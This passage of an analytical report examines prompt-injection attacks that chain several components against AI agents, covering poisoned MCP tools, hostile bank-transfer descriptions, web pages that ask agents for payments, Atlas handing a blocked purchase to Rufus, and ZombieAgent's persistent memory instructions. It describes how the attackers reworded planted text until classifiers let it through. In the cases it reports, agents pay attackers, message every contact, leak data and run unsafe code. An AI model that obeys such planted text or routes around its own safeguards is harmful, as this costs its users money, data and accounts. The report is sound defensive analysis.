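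The table also shows that attacks combining several components can succeed more often than attacks using only one. In Cursor, a planted description succeeded 40 to 66.7 percent of the time on its own and 66.7 to 100 percent of the time when a second tool's code completed the attack. Huang and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to recognise an attack when no single part contains all of it.

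However, the comparison changes both the number of components and what the model has to generate. With the description alone, the model has to generate the harmful action itself, such as a command that deletes files. With the second tool, it generates only an argument, and code that it may never see carries out the harmful action. Hiding the harm from the model could therefore explain the higher success rate better than the number of components does. Hostile code in a tool or in the configuration file succeeded in every run without any planted text, because the host applications did not check it. When the team added a third stage to three of the routes, average success fell from 68.7 to 58.0 percent.

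The choice of application mattered as much as the model. Claude Desktop blocked all the attacks in the table that used built-in tools. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its security mechanisms, but it may instead have given the model fewer dangerous tools, and the figures can't separate the two explanations. Sonnet 4.5 generally resisted planted text better than Sonnet 4.0 in Cursor, but in Claude Desktop it was much more vulnerable to responses that used a second tool. An application's owner therefore can't assume that a newer model will make it safer. All five models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

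The percentages also do not apply directly to the WhatsApp attack. The study excluded attacks between servers, on the grounds that they largely extend the same mechanism. In its experiments, the attacker wrote both tools, whereas in the WhatsApp case the tool that sent the data was legitimate.

### How well Connor detects them

The same team built a detector called Connor, which compares what a server does with what it is supposed to do. Connor first checks the command that starts the server. It then uses a language model to separate each tool's stated purpose from any instructions hidden in its description. Next, it runs the server in a simulated application, generates ordinary requests for each tool and records which parts of the code run. After each step, a language model judges whether the behaviour fits the stated purpose, and Connor allows the step, warns the user or blocks the server.

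The team tested Connor on 130 harmless servers and 134 malicious ones, 114 of its own and 20 from other researchers. Connor caught 91.1 percent of the malicious servers, and 98.4 percent of its alarms were correct. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, the strongest of the three rival scanners, caught almost the same share, 91.0 percent, but only 81.8 percent of its alarms were correct.

Connor's detection rate was also much lower on external servers than on those the team built. It missed nine of the 20 external servers, while its overall rate implies about three misses among the team's own 114. Huang and colleagues point out that eight of the nine had goals outside Connor's scope, such as returning false information. Connor caught 11 of the 12 external servers within its scope.

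The team then ran Connor on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces. It raised nine alarms, and manual inspection confirmed two. One server was a PDF tool that gave an attacker remote access to the computer. The other was a to-do list that used the combination in the table's last column: a response from one tool steered the model into calling a second tool, whose code searched for cryptocurrency wallet files and sent their contents away. AI-Infra-Guard and a scanner from Ant Group found the same two servers, but raised 163 and 575 false alarms respectively. It is unknown how many malicious servers all the scanners missed.

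Two confirmed cases in 1,672 is about 0.1 percent. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan that found poisoned tools in 5.5 percent of a random sample of 83 servers. The difference may be due more to the scanners than to the servers. Invariant Labs' scanner, MCP-Scan, raised 212 alarms on the marketplace servers, all of them false.

Tests also give different detection rates for MCP-Scan. It caught 58.2 percent of the malicious servers in the comparison with Connor, but only four of 120 in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025). The two studies used different servers. Huang and colleagues also counted any security alert as a detection, while *When MCP Servers Attack* required the scanner to identify the actual attack.

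Connor's marketplace results also leave out many of the servers that matter most for multi-component attacks. The team collected 13,526 servers but tested only the 1,802 that could run without further configuration. A server for a payment or messaging account normally needs the owner's credentials, so this selection would exclude it.

The fact-of-the-day server could also have passed the simulated test. Its description was harmless on the first launch, and on the second the simulation would still have had no WhatsApp tool for the planted instructions to redirect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Connor can miss attacks that do not become active during monitoring. They propose running it inside the live application, where it could follow calls across several tools, but the published detection rates come from the simulation.

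## Bank transfers and web pages that target payment assistants

A payment can be the harmful result of a multi-component attack or the means of delivering it. Hostile text can lead an assistant to send money or, as in the Stripe case, to issue a coupon. An attacker can also put hostile text in the description field of a bank transfer, where it reaches any assistant that reads the recipient's transactions.

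### A two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

Blue41, a security firm, used a bank transfer to attack the assistant in online bank bunq's app as a test. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that the attacker only had to send the target €0.02 with hostile text in the description. The attack needed no malware and no access to the target's phone. The attacker presumably needed the target's account number, which people give to anyone who has to pay them.

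The rest of the attack happened when the customer asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions. Software fetched the records, including the attacker's description, and placed them in the model's context window. The assistant then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Unlike a phishing email, the message appeared in the bank's app, and it could refer to real transactions because the model had just read them.

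The demonstration ended with the assistant displaying a message. Vissers and Van hamme do not report that the assistant could move money, and an attacker would have gained nothing until a customer believed the message and acted on it. The harmful step was therefore the assistant's answer, and a developer who reviewed only the assistant's tools would miss this risk because answering the user does not require a tool. In their post, Vissers and Van hamme do not name the model or say how many attempts they made, so the attack success rate is unknown.

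The bank's assistant had guardrails, but they did not catch the description because it did not look hostile on its own. It became dangerous only once the model used it to write an answer.

Blue41 discussed several repairs with bunq: giving the model fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in answers, and monitoring for unusual answers. The two companies then confirmed that the bank's changes had resolved the flaw. Blue41's post doesn't specify which repairs the bank adopted or how widely the companies tested them. Withholding the transfer description from the model would be the most dependable repair, but the assistant would then struggle to find a particular transfer, such as last month's rent. Blue41 sells the kind of monitoring it recommended, and a later copy of its post leaves out the bank's name and ends by offering the firm's help.

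### A payment reference that turned into code

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar route into the chatbot of an unnamed business bank where the firm had an account. The bank's website treated parts of the chatbot's answers as web code instead of plain text. This old flaw, called cross-site scripting, lets an attacker run a script inside someone else's logged-in session.

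The firm sent two transfers of one cent each. When the chatbot listed the month's transactions, it turned their reference texts into working code, and the browser ran it. The script only fetched the user's email address, as harmless proof. A hostile script could have sent the bank other requests in the customer's name, and the firm believed that only the bank's extra login check would then have prevented theft. The rules for euro transfers exclude characters that web code needs, but the model added them when it wrote out the references. A conventional page listing the same transactions would not have done so, which would have made it much harder to attack.

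This demonstration was less complete than the one at bunq. The testers were wary of sending many hostile transfers through a live bank, so in the recorded test they repeated some of the attack's instructions in their own question to the chatbot, which a real customer would not do. The firm showed that text from a transfer could run as code, but not that two transfers and an innocent question were enough to make this happen.

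The bank fixed the flaw on 15 July 2026, two days after the report. In a quick retest, the firm found that the website now seemed to treat all the chatbot's answers as plain text. Ordinary software can enforce that rule whatever the model generates, but the rule would not have helped against the phishing message at bunq, which could cause harm as plain text.

### Web pages that ask agents for money

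A web page is an inexpensive way for an attacker to reach agents with payment tools. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026) lists ten live pages on which the security firm Forcepoint found instructions for AI systems. One page contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, including a payment link and the steps for confirming it, in a part of its code that browsers do not display. Another contained instructions meant to send agents to a donation link on Stripe.

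Sewani concludes from the detail in the PayPal instructions that the attacker meant them for immediate use. They would also fit a prank or an experiment, since some of the other pages on his list only try to make a model write nonsense. He doesn't report any agent making a payment. Forcepoint found the pages by searching for stock phrases, so the list can't show how common such pages are or how many use less familiar wording. Google published its own evidence in the same week, drawn from a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint is therefore not the only firm to have found attempts of this general kind.

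In July 2026, Zscaler, another security firm, reported web pages whose operators sought much smaller payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. Its operators had filled it with search terms so that a developer's agent would find it when looking for help. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence key as the way to clear an error. The agent could pay through a Stripe link or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet address. After the cryptocurrency payment, the site produced a fake key.

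Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the scheme was partly an ordinary fraud that also targeted AI agents. Zscaler linked it to ten GitHub repositories, each leading to a similar site. SC Media reports that the other sites sought small payments for things such as market analyses or settling copyright disputes. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low prices might be deliberate. A charge of $1 to $5 is unlikely to set off a fraud alert and falls within a typical agent's spending limit, while a $5,000 payment could set off an alert and exceed that limit.

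### Four of 26 models paid

Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, and instructed it to help developers and choose its own tools. Zscaler then tested the agent on the fake library site with 26 models. Four made the payment: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money.

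Four out of 26 is a share of models, not an attack success rate, and it depends on which models Zscaler chose. Zscaler does not report how many times it tested each one. If it tested each model only once, a model that pays 30 percent of the time would have had a 70 percent chance of appearing safe.

Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the maximum exposure. This probably made little difference for this page, since most limits would allow a $3 payment. Requiring human approval would have mattered more, but Zscaler doesn't mention any such requirement.

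Zscaler also tested a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden text intended to make models recommend it as the real DeBank, with no request for payment. None of the 26 models accepted the false site when Zscaler supplied the genuine one for comparison. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the false one in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another.

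A model's resistance also varies from one hostile text to the next. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) planted an instruction in a marketplace entry for a payment service, directing payments to the attacker's wallet. Louck ran 180 trials on each of eight models and counted a trial as a success if the model selected the attacker's wallet address. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large selected it in 99 to 100 percent of trials, GPT-4o in 68 percent and Llama 3.3 70B in 10 percent. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never selected it.

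Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted 180 times in Louck's trials but paid in Zscaler's test. One plausible reason is that Louck's text diverted a payment to an unfamiliar wallet, which resembles theft, while Zscaler's page presented a small fee as a normal part of the task. The two agents also had different instructions and tools, so the cause remains uncertain. Louck credits the resistant models' alignment training, noting that Claude 3 Haiku never failed despite being a small model. But the trials did not measure training, and the Gemini result suggests that a perfect score against one text is weak evidence that a model will resist another.

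### What a signed payment mandate proves

A merchant who receives an order from an agent can't tell from the order alone whether the agent's user wanted it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, signed records of what the user has authorised. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 of the protocol, which Google released in April 2026. When the user is present, a purchase runs as follows.

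1. The user's shopping agent, which runs on a language model, chooses goods from the merchant and assembles a cart.
2. The merchant signs a record of the checkout.
3. The agent prepares two mandates. The checkout mandate authorises this purchase, and the payment mandate authorises this amount.
4. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the mandates to the user and starts the signing if the user agrees.
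5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, verifies the payment mandate and issues a token for this payment.
6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the record it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token fits the checkout and then settles the payment.

Both mandates contain H(C), a hash of the merchant's signed record C. If someone later raises the price or swaps an item, the record changes to C′. The payment then fails because H(C′) does not match the H(C) in the mandates.

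The user can also leave before the purchase, after signing open mandates that set limits, such as a budget or a list of permitted merchants, and name the agent's public key. The agent later signs the mandates for a particular purchase itself, and the merchant and the credential provider check that those mandates stay within the limits.

Mandates also expire. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the reuse of old mandates in version 0.1, and version 0.2 added its own defences.

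| Check | What it should stop | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature from an authorised key | A mandate forged by an outsider | A mandate that a deceived agent prepared and the user signed |
| Matching hashes | A change to the cart after signing | A wrong choice of goods before signing |
| The user's limits | A payment over budget or to a merchant not on the list | A bad purchase within the limits |
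| Expiry and single use | A second payment from the same mandate | A first payment made for a false reason |

Together, the checks prove that an authorised key signed these terms and that nobody changed them afterwards, but not that the agent had good reasons for choosing them.

If the seller of the fake licence key accepted AP2, it could sign a genuine checkout for $3. The hashes would match, and the payment would go through. A user who was present would see the charge first, but might approve a small fee that seemed to be part of the task. If the user was away, a list of permitted merchants could block the payment, but a $50 budget would not. An agent that also had a cryptocurrency tool could pay the attacker's wallet without any mandate.

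Hostile text can also affect the limits, because the agent drafts the open mandates before the user approves them. Aviv and colleagues say one possible result is a looser list of merchants. The trusted surface should then display the longer list, but the user still has to notice the extra name.

### Deceiving the agent before it signs

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested a shopping agent they had built on AP2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. Without an attack, the agent returned sensible products in all ten trials. When they planted an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted. The mandates remained valid throughout.

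The experiment was small, with one model, one request and synthetic data. It succeeded in all ten trials, but with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as about 70 percent. Debi and colleagues also measured the ranking, not completed purchases. They used the procedure in which the user approves the cart, so an attentive buyer could still have rejected the wrong shoes. The user doesn't have that chance when they have left and the agent signs alone.

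The merchant's agent can be a target too. In one arrangement that Aviv and colleagues studied, the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent use the same MCP server. A hostile server could give false product data to one and a false price to the other. The merchant might then sign an incorrect checkout record, and every later hash would match it.

Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them as high. One of the eight, poisoning the agent's context before signing, scores 7.2 out of 10. They average a conventional severity score of 8.3 with a score of 6.5 for features of the agent, such as its autonomy, then multiply by 0.97 because nobody has yet observed the attack in production. High ratings start at 7.0, so if they had scored a single agent feature half a point lower, the result would have been 6.9, a medium rating. The rating is therefore less informative than how the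 attack works. They demonstrated the attack on their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available.

Their analysis assumes that software carries out the protocol's required checks correctly. Louck examined Google's sample code for version 0.2 and reports 14 flaws in the protocol and its code, none of which requires deceiving a model. For example, a merchant's tool server accepted calls without authentication, and two simultaneous requests can both redeem the same payment token. In a timing experiment, double payments occurred in 30 to 57 percent of trials with two worker processes, depending on the delay between check and payment, and in no trials with a single process.

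Louck attributes three of the flaws to the AP2 specification itself, including its failure to enforce limits on who receives the money. If that is right, a list of permitted merchants offers less protection than it appears to.

Louck tested only the missing authentication against a live server, and no experiment moved real funds. The evidence for the other AP2 flaws comes from code analysis, and Louck withheld the exact code locations until October 2026, so readers of the July preprint could not easily check them. Developers may also correct the sample code before they use it with real payments. Google's reward programme for open-source flaws declined the AP2 reports because of the project's tier, so its decision does not show whether the flaws are real.

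### Where money was lost

Neither Forcepoint nor Zscaler confirmed any victims of the web pages. Zscaler found that the wallet on the fake library site had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler suggested they might have come from earlier attacks. It did not report on payments through the Stripe link, which leave no public record.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless claims that the campaigns caused financial losses. The entry is AI-generated and appears in a monitor of AI incidents that the OECD warns does not represent its official views. The claim may come from Zscaler's conclusion, which describes the sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact".

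A case from May 2026 has better evidence of a loss. Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, had a linked cryptocurrency wallet, and a separate program, Bankrbot, could make transfers from it on command. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker reportedly began by sending the wallet a membership token for the Bankr service. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* found that this widened the wallet's transfer privileges.

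The attacker then reportedly got Grok to post a public reply that contained a transfer command and Bankrbot's name. Bankrbot carried out the command, and three billion DRB tokens left the wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), another AI-generated entry, gives their value as $150,000 to $200,000.

Grok's public reply served as the command, so Grok did not have to call a payment tool. If Bankrbot checked which account had posted the reply, the check would have passed even though the instruction came from a stranger, because Grok did post the reply. A signed message from Grok would have had the same weakness.

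CryptoSlate could not examine the attacker's original post because it was no longer online, so the explanation of how he influenced Grok relies on other people's descriptions. The transfer is easier to verify because blockchain transactions are public. A todayonchain.com summary of the article reports that most of the funds came back.

The Decoder reported that a player won real money in the game Freysa by persuading a chatbot to release a prize pool. The game invited players to try this, so the payout was not theft.

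Losses from the $3 pages would be much harder to find than the Grok transfer. A victim could mistake the charge for an ordinary software fee, and outsiders can't see what the Stripe account behind the link received. The lack of a confirmed victim is therefore only weak evidence that nobody paid.

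## When a safeguard covers one component and not the next

In the Grok case, a program that could only post text got a second program to send money. Zenity, a security firm, produced a similar result with two consumer products. OpenAI's Atlas browser would not complete the purchase of a tablet on Amazon, but Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, placed the order when Atlas prompted it. Zenity presented the test at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, along with another test in which Atlas messaged everyone in a user's WhatsApp contacts.

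### From a newsletter to a contact list

OpenAI launched the Atlas browser in October 2025 and set 9 August 2026 as its withdrawal date. Its built-in agent could read pages, click and type while the user was logged in to other sites. The same-origin policy in browsers normally stops a script on one site from reading or operating a page on another, but it doesn't restrict an agent that moves from tab to tab as the user would.

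The WhatsApp attack, which Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes, began with a comment that the researchers planted under a post on X.

1. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from the thread.
2. The comment sent Atlas to a website that Zenity had built to look like part of the sign-up.
3. The site presented several further tasks as steps in signing up. They involved WhatsApp Web, the browser version of the messaging service.
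4. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, read the contact list and sent every contact the same message from the user's account.

The message asked the recipients to sign up for the newsletter too, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026). It therefore directed them to the page that had hijacked Atlas. As in the earlier WhatsApp experiments, the attack did not require a flaw in WhatsApp.

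Atlas had the strongest protections of any browser Zenity tested. Five controls played a part in the two attacks:

| Control in Atlas | What it was meant to do | Result in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page classifier | Recognise a hostile page | Stopped a crude first page but not a later one |
| Prompt injection classifier | Recognise planted instructions | Stopped early versions but not later ones |
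| Sensitive-site classifier | Judge whether the user wanted to act on a site such as WhatsApp | Stopped early attempts but not later ones |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Make the model ask before sending a message | The model asked at first, but not in the final attack |
| Purchase block | Keep the agent from pressing the final purchase button | Held every time |

Zenity rewrote and rearranged its planted text until it passed the three classifiers. The fourth control failed much as Claude's question to the owner did in the coupon case, because the planted text already contained the user's consent. Atlas also displayed a red warning for a sensitive site while it messaged the contacts, but the warning didn't stop the messages, so it could help only a user who was watching.

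Zenity calls the first four controls soft boundaries because each depends on a model's judgement. It calls the purchase block a hard boundary, meaning a limit enforced by ordinary code. The researchers inferred this after trying to get past the block for a couple of days, but a very strict classifier might have looked the same from outside. They don't say how many attempts either attack took, so the success rates are unknown. OpenAI says it has since strengthened the protections.

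Researchers at the University of Washington also attacked Atlas successfully, using one website to steal information from another site embedded in it. They found that browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

### Why Rufus needed no deception

The Amazon test started with the same kind of comment on X. Atlas put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, then stopped at the purchase button. Zenity then got Atlas to open a chat with Rufus and ask it to complete the order. Rufus placed the order and charged the customer's card, although its chat message described the tablet as an Xbox.

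The customer's own logged-in account sent Rufus a request to buy the contents of the cart, which Rufus was designed to handle. An honest customer could have typed the same words, so a prompt injection filter on Rufus would have had no hostile text to detect. Rufus was a confused deputy, like the crockery shop's assistant, but its instructions came from another confused deputy.

To refuse this order while accepting honest ones, Rufus would have needed to know several things:

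- A program had typed the request.
- The user had asked that program only to sign up for a newsletter.
- The idea of buying a tablet came from a stranger's web page.
- OpenAI's software had just stopped the program from placing the same order.

The first fact would not have been enough, because Amazon encourages purchases by software. P2PI's *Amazon's Rufus Levels Up Agentic Shopping Features, Personalization* reports that Rufus can buy a product automatically when it reaches a set price. Amazon renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, and Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) lists the same feature as Auto-Buy. The other three facts were available only on the Atlas side. Atlas could have typed them into the chat, but a hijacked agent can't be relied on to report that it has been hijacked.

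Amazon did have one warning sign, a new delivery address followed by an order. It could require a fresh confirmation whenever that happens, without knowing anything about agents. This would inconvenience people who send presents, and the confirmation would have to go somewhere Atlas could not answer it, such as the customer's phone.

OpenAI's block applied to a button, but the harm was the purchase, and Atlas could treat a message to Rufus as ordinary typing. To close this gap in the browser, OpenAI would have to identify every chat box on every site that can spend money. Amazon could close it more easily, since the button and Rufus presumably both lead to its ordering system, where one rule could cover both. However, the evidence that the user wanted only a newsletter was in OpenAI's software, where Amazon couldn't see it.

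The same problem can arise whenever one agent can ask another to act. Suppose agent A is not allowed to take action x but can send text to agent B, which acts for the same user and is allowed to take x. If B treats A's requests as the user's, A can in effect take x. The ban on A holds only if no agent that A can reach, directly or through others, will take x on request. A shop that adds an assistant to its website can therefore weaken a limit in someone else's browser without any change to the browser's code.

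Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes other attacks that involved a second AI system. In one, Perplexity's browser Comet gave an attacker control of the user's computer through chat software for locally run models. Another, on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension, used a second copy of Claude to reset the victim's passwords.

Zenity recommends hard limits in code, and the purchase block is good evidence for them. But such limits cover only the cases their programmers thought of. Perplexity added a hard block to keep Comet away from local files, and Zenity got past it twice.

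### The search field beside the chat box

A gap can also exist between two text fields in the same app. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes Rein Security's research on a major retailer's shopping assistant. Rein found the flaws on 12 March 2026 and published them on 16 July, withholding the retailer's name for legal reasons.

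The assistant appeared to have a classifier that kept conversations to shopping. The app filtered the chat box more strictly than its ordinary search field, which became the main way in. Rein describes five stages:

1. The assistant's product comparison feature fetched content from outside websites, so the researchers could supply a page of their own.
2. They found that the app handled search queries differently, which let instructions past the classifier.
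3. They obtained parts of the assistant's internal prompt and information about its tools.
4. They say they then ran their own code in the system behind the assistant.
5. They found keys for Google Maps in the mobile app's traffic, which they had decrypted.

The fifth stage looks like a separate finding, because someone who can decrypt the traffic of their own copy of the app can read a key in it without attacking the assistant.

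The fourth stage would be by far the most serious, but it is the hardest to judge because a language model asked to run a command can generate a convincing result without running anything. Better evidence would be an effect outside the conversation, such as a connection from the retailer's system to a server the researchers control. SecurityInfoWatch reports no such evidence. If the code did run, the possible damage would depend on where it ran. An isolated container with no customer data is much less useful to an attacker than a server that can reach the order system.

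Because the retailer is unnamed, customers can't tell whether they use the affected app, and nobody outside the two companies can repeat the test, examine the assistant's permissions or ask the retailer whether it accepts the findings. Outsiders also can't check Rein's claim that the flaws were still there on 16 July, 125 days after it reported them.

Rein wanted to show that companies rely too much on gateways, which inspect the prompts entering a model and the answers leaving it. The search field is weak evidence for this, since the retailer could apply the same filter there. The comparison feature is better evidence, because a shopper's request to compare two products is harmless and the hostile text arrives later, when the assistant fetches a page. A gateway that inspects only the shopper's request would miss that text, though the retailer could add another check on fetched pages.

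### A chatbot's answer in an administrator's browser

Quarkslab, another security firm, found its attack chain while testing a client's live system. To protect the client, it published a reconstruction built around a fictional medical assistant. The reconstruction uses a different model because the original was no longer available, so it shows how the flaws fitted together but not how susceptible the original model was to the attack.

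The attacker started with an ordinary account and the chatbot.

1. He got the chatbot to include web code in an answer. The website ran the code instead of displaying it, the same flaw that Positive Security found at a business bank. At this stage, the code ran only in the attacker's own browser.
2. The code could read the session cookie, a token that shows the website that a user has logged in.
3. The website had no button for sharing conversations, but its server gave any conversation to any logged-in user who had the address.
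4. The attacker could send the address of his conversation to an administrator. If the administrator opened it, the code would send the administrator's cookie to the attacker, who could then use the site as that administrator.

In this case, only the first step of the attack relied on the model. The rest used ordinary web flaws that a conventional security review should catch. A reviewer who looked at each flaw separately might still have rated the chatbot's flaw as minor, because on its own it let the attacker harm only himself.

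Some of the possible repairs would have helped more than others. Protecting the cookie from scripts would stop the attacker from copying it, but his code could still act in the administrator's name while the page was open. Checking who owns a conversation would protect most users, but administrators may need to read flagged conversations, so the check would have to let them in. Quarkslab's main recommendation is to treat every answer from the model as untrusted and make it safe before displaying it, which removes the code no matter who opens the conversation.

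The attacker needed all these flaws, so properly fixing one could have stopped the attack. Atlas's purchase block did little by itself because the attacker needed only one open route and had one through Rufus.

### What an approval covered

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes similar gaps in two commercial agents that their team at IBM Research tested in 2025. They don't name the products either, but they had access to the first one's code and explain in some detail how it works.

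The first agent helped developers fix bugs on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. An outsider could write a bug report, and the agent began work when the code's owner tagged it. The agent's developers considered the tag sufficient approval, arguing that the owner was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the agent read the report's raw text, which could contain instructions that did not appear in the formatted version the owner saw.

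The agent could run only commands on an approved list, but some of these could start other programs. The researchers used them to run their own code on the computer that hosted the agent. From there they could reach stored copies of code from other projects that used the service. One owner's tag could therefore expose the code of people who had not approved anything in that report.

The second product let customers build their own agents. When the researchers requested code that would give them remote access to the host, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but still generated and ran it. The product also had a debugging screen that ran a customer's code directly. A model that refused unsafe requests would have fixed the first problem but not the second, because code entered on the debugging screen never passed through the model.

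### Spread from one account to the next

Each message in the WhatsApp attack could in principle lead to another hijacked account. *ZombieAgent*, by the security firm Radware, describes an earlier attempt to make an attack on ChatGPT spread by email. Radware reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

The victim had connected ChatGPT to a Gmail account with a hostile email in its inbox. When the victim asked ChatGPT to do something with the mail, it read the hostile email, collected addresses from the inbox and passed them to the attacker's server. The server then sent the same email to each address.

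| | Atlas and WhatsApp | ZombieAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sends the next message | The victim's own account | The attacker's server |
| Why the recipient might trust it | It comes from someone they know | The recipient doesn't need to trust it |
| What the recipient must do | Use a vulnerable agent to accept the invitation | Ask ChatGPT to do something with a connected mailbox |
| What stays behind | The account doesn't mention anything lasting | Memory entries, in another version of the attack |

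A service can interrupt the two attacks at different points. WhatsApp could detect that one account was suddenly messaging all its contacts. In the ZombieAgent attack, an email provider would not see mass mailing from the victim's account, but it could block the attacker's server or filter the hostile email as spam. The stolen addresses left through OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the victim's computer would probably have missed them.

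Radware's other version used ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use memory in a chat after it had used a connected service, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the mailbox.

The attack began when the user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT, which saved two instructions from it. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message and to follow the instructions in that email. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The user had to share the file only once, and the effect continued in new chats. The attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending another email. Radware also altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to misleading medical advice.

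A second OpenAI rule had a similar gap. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from changing the web addresses it opened, so that it couldn't add stolen data to them, but Radware got data out without changing any addresses.

Bugcrowd, the company that received Radware's report for OpenAI, reproduced the ZombieAgent attack on 30 September. Radware claims a 100 percent success rate for an improved version but doesn't give the number of attempts. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, Radware did not explain how OpenAI's fix works, so it is unclear whether the fix closed the whole route or only the version that Radware demonstrated.

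Radware (2026) warned in its announcement that the flaw could fuel a "worm-like attack campaign". A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next, and whether it keeps spreading depends on how many new victims each victim produces. If an attack reaches c new people, a share a of them use a vulnerable agent in the necessary way, and the attack then succeeds with probability s, the average number of new victims is:

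R = c × a × s

The attack grows only while R is above 1. For example, if Atlas messaged 200 contacts and the attack worked half the time, more than 1 percent of those contacts would have to send a vulnerable agent to the page while logged in to WhatsApp Web. Later rounds would reach fewer new people, since friends have many contacts in common.

For ZombieAgent, *a* is the share of recipients who have connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and ask it to do something with their mail. It could be higher than in the WhatsApp attack, because such requests are routine and the recipient doesn't have to accept an invitation. Radware puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million but doesn't say how many had connected a mailbox.

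Neither firm reports that a recipient's account went on to infect anyone else, so these attacks demonstrated the first step of a worm. For Atlas, the next step would have been difficult in practice because most people on an ordinary contact list would have had no AI browser to hijack. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* describes the adoption of these browsers as modest.

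## What controlled experiments on chained tool attacks found

The firms behind the coupon and Atlas attacks published no success rates, but three research teams have measured how often attacks succeeded under fixed conditions. The attacker acted as the user in one study, through a record in a business application in another, and through a web page in the third.

### A sequence in which every step looks harmless

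Suppose the owner of the crockery shop keeps a fern and relies on calendar reminders to water it. A colleague who dislikes the fern also has access to the shop's assistant, and makes three requests in the course of a morning:

1. Send the watering reminders by email instead of to the owner's phone.
2. File automatic reminders in a folder of their own, so that they don't clutter the inbox.
3. Empty that folder every night.

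Each request is ordinary housekeeping that the assistant has no reason to refuse. Together, the requests make the owner unlikely to see another reminder, and the fern dies.

A filter that checks each tool call before it runs would not help. The third call empties a folder of old reminders. The same call is harmless in an office where the reminders also reach people's phones. A filter that checks only the call must treat both offices the same way, so it either blocks a harmless clean-up or lets the attack through. To distinguish them, it would need to check the settings that the first two calls changed. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, makes the more general point that the individual operations can be legitimate, and their order, arguments and authorisation determine whether the combination crosses a protected boundary.

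Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, built a system that generates such sequences automatically. STAC stands for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, and the team first published it in September 2025. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) groups it with other attacks that leave every component unmodified and that would disappear if each component ran alone. The system works in five steps:

1. A generator plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last does harm.
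2. A verifier runs the calls in a simulated environment and repairs any that fail.
3. A prompt writer composes user messages that would naturally lead to every call except the last. With the calls and their results, these messages form a ready-made conversation history.
4. A planner sends the agent under test up to three live messages to get it to make the final call.
5. A judge scores the result, and counts a success only if the agent fully achieved the harmful goal.

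All five are language models, and GPT-4.1 filled every role except the prompt writer's.

### What the 91 percent measures

Li and colleagues produced 483 cases, 390 of them in four elaborate simulations, including a bank account and an office, and the rest in simpler ones. They tested eight models, the newest from June 2025. On average, the attack succeeded in 80.0 percent of cases after the first live message and 91.2 percent after the third. The final rate was above 90 percent for seven models and 77.8 percent for the eighth, Magistral Small. That lower rate is not evidence of better resistance, because Magistral Small hardly ever refused, and the researchers think it sometimes lacked the skill to do what the attacker wanted.

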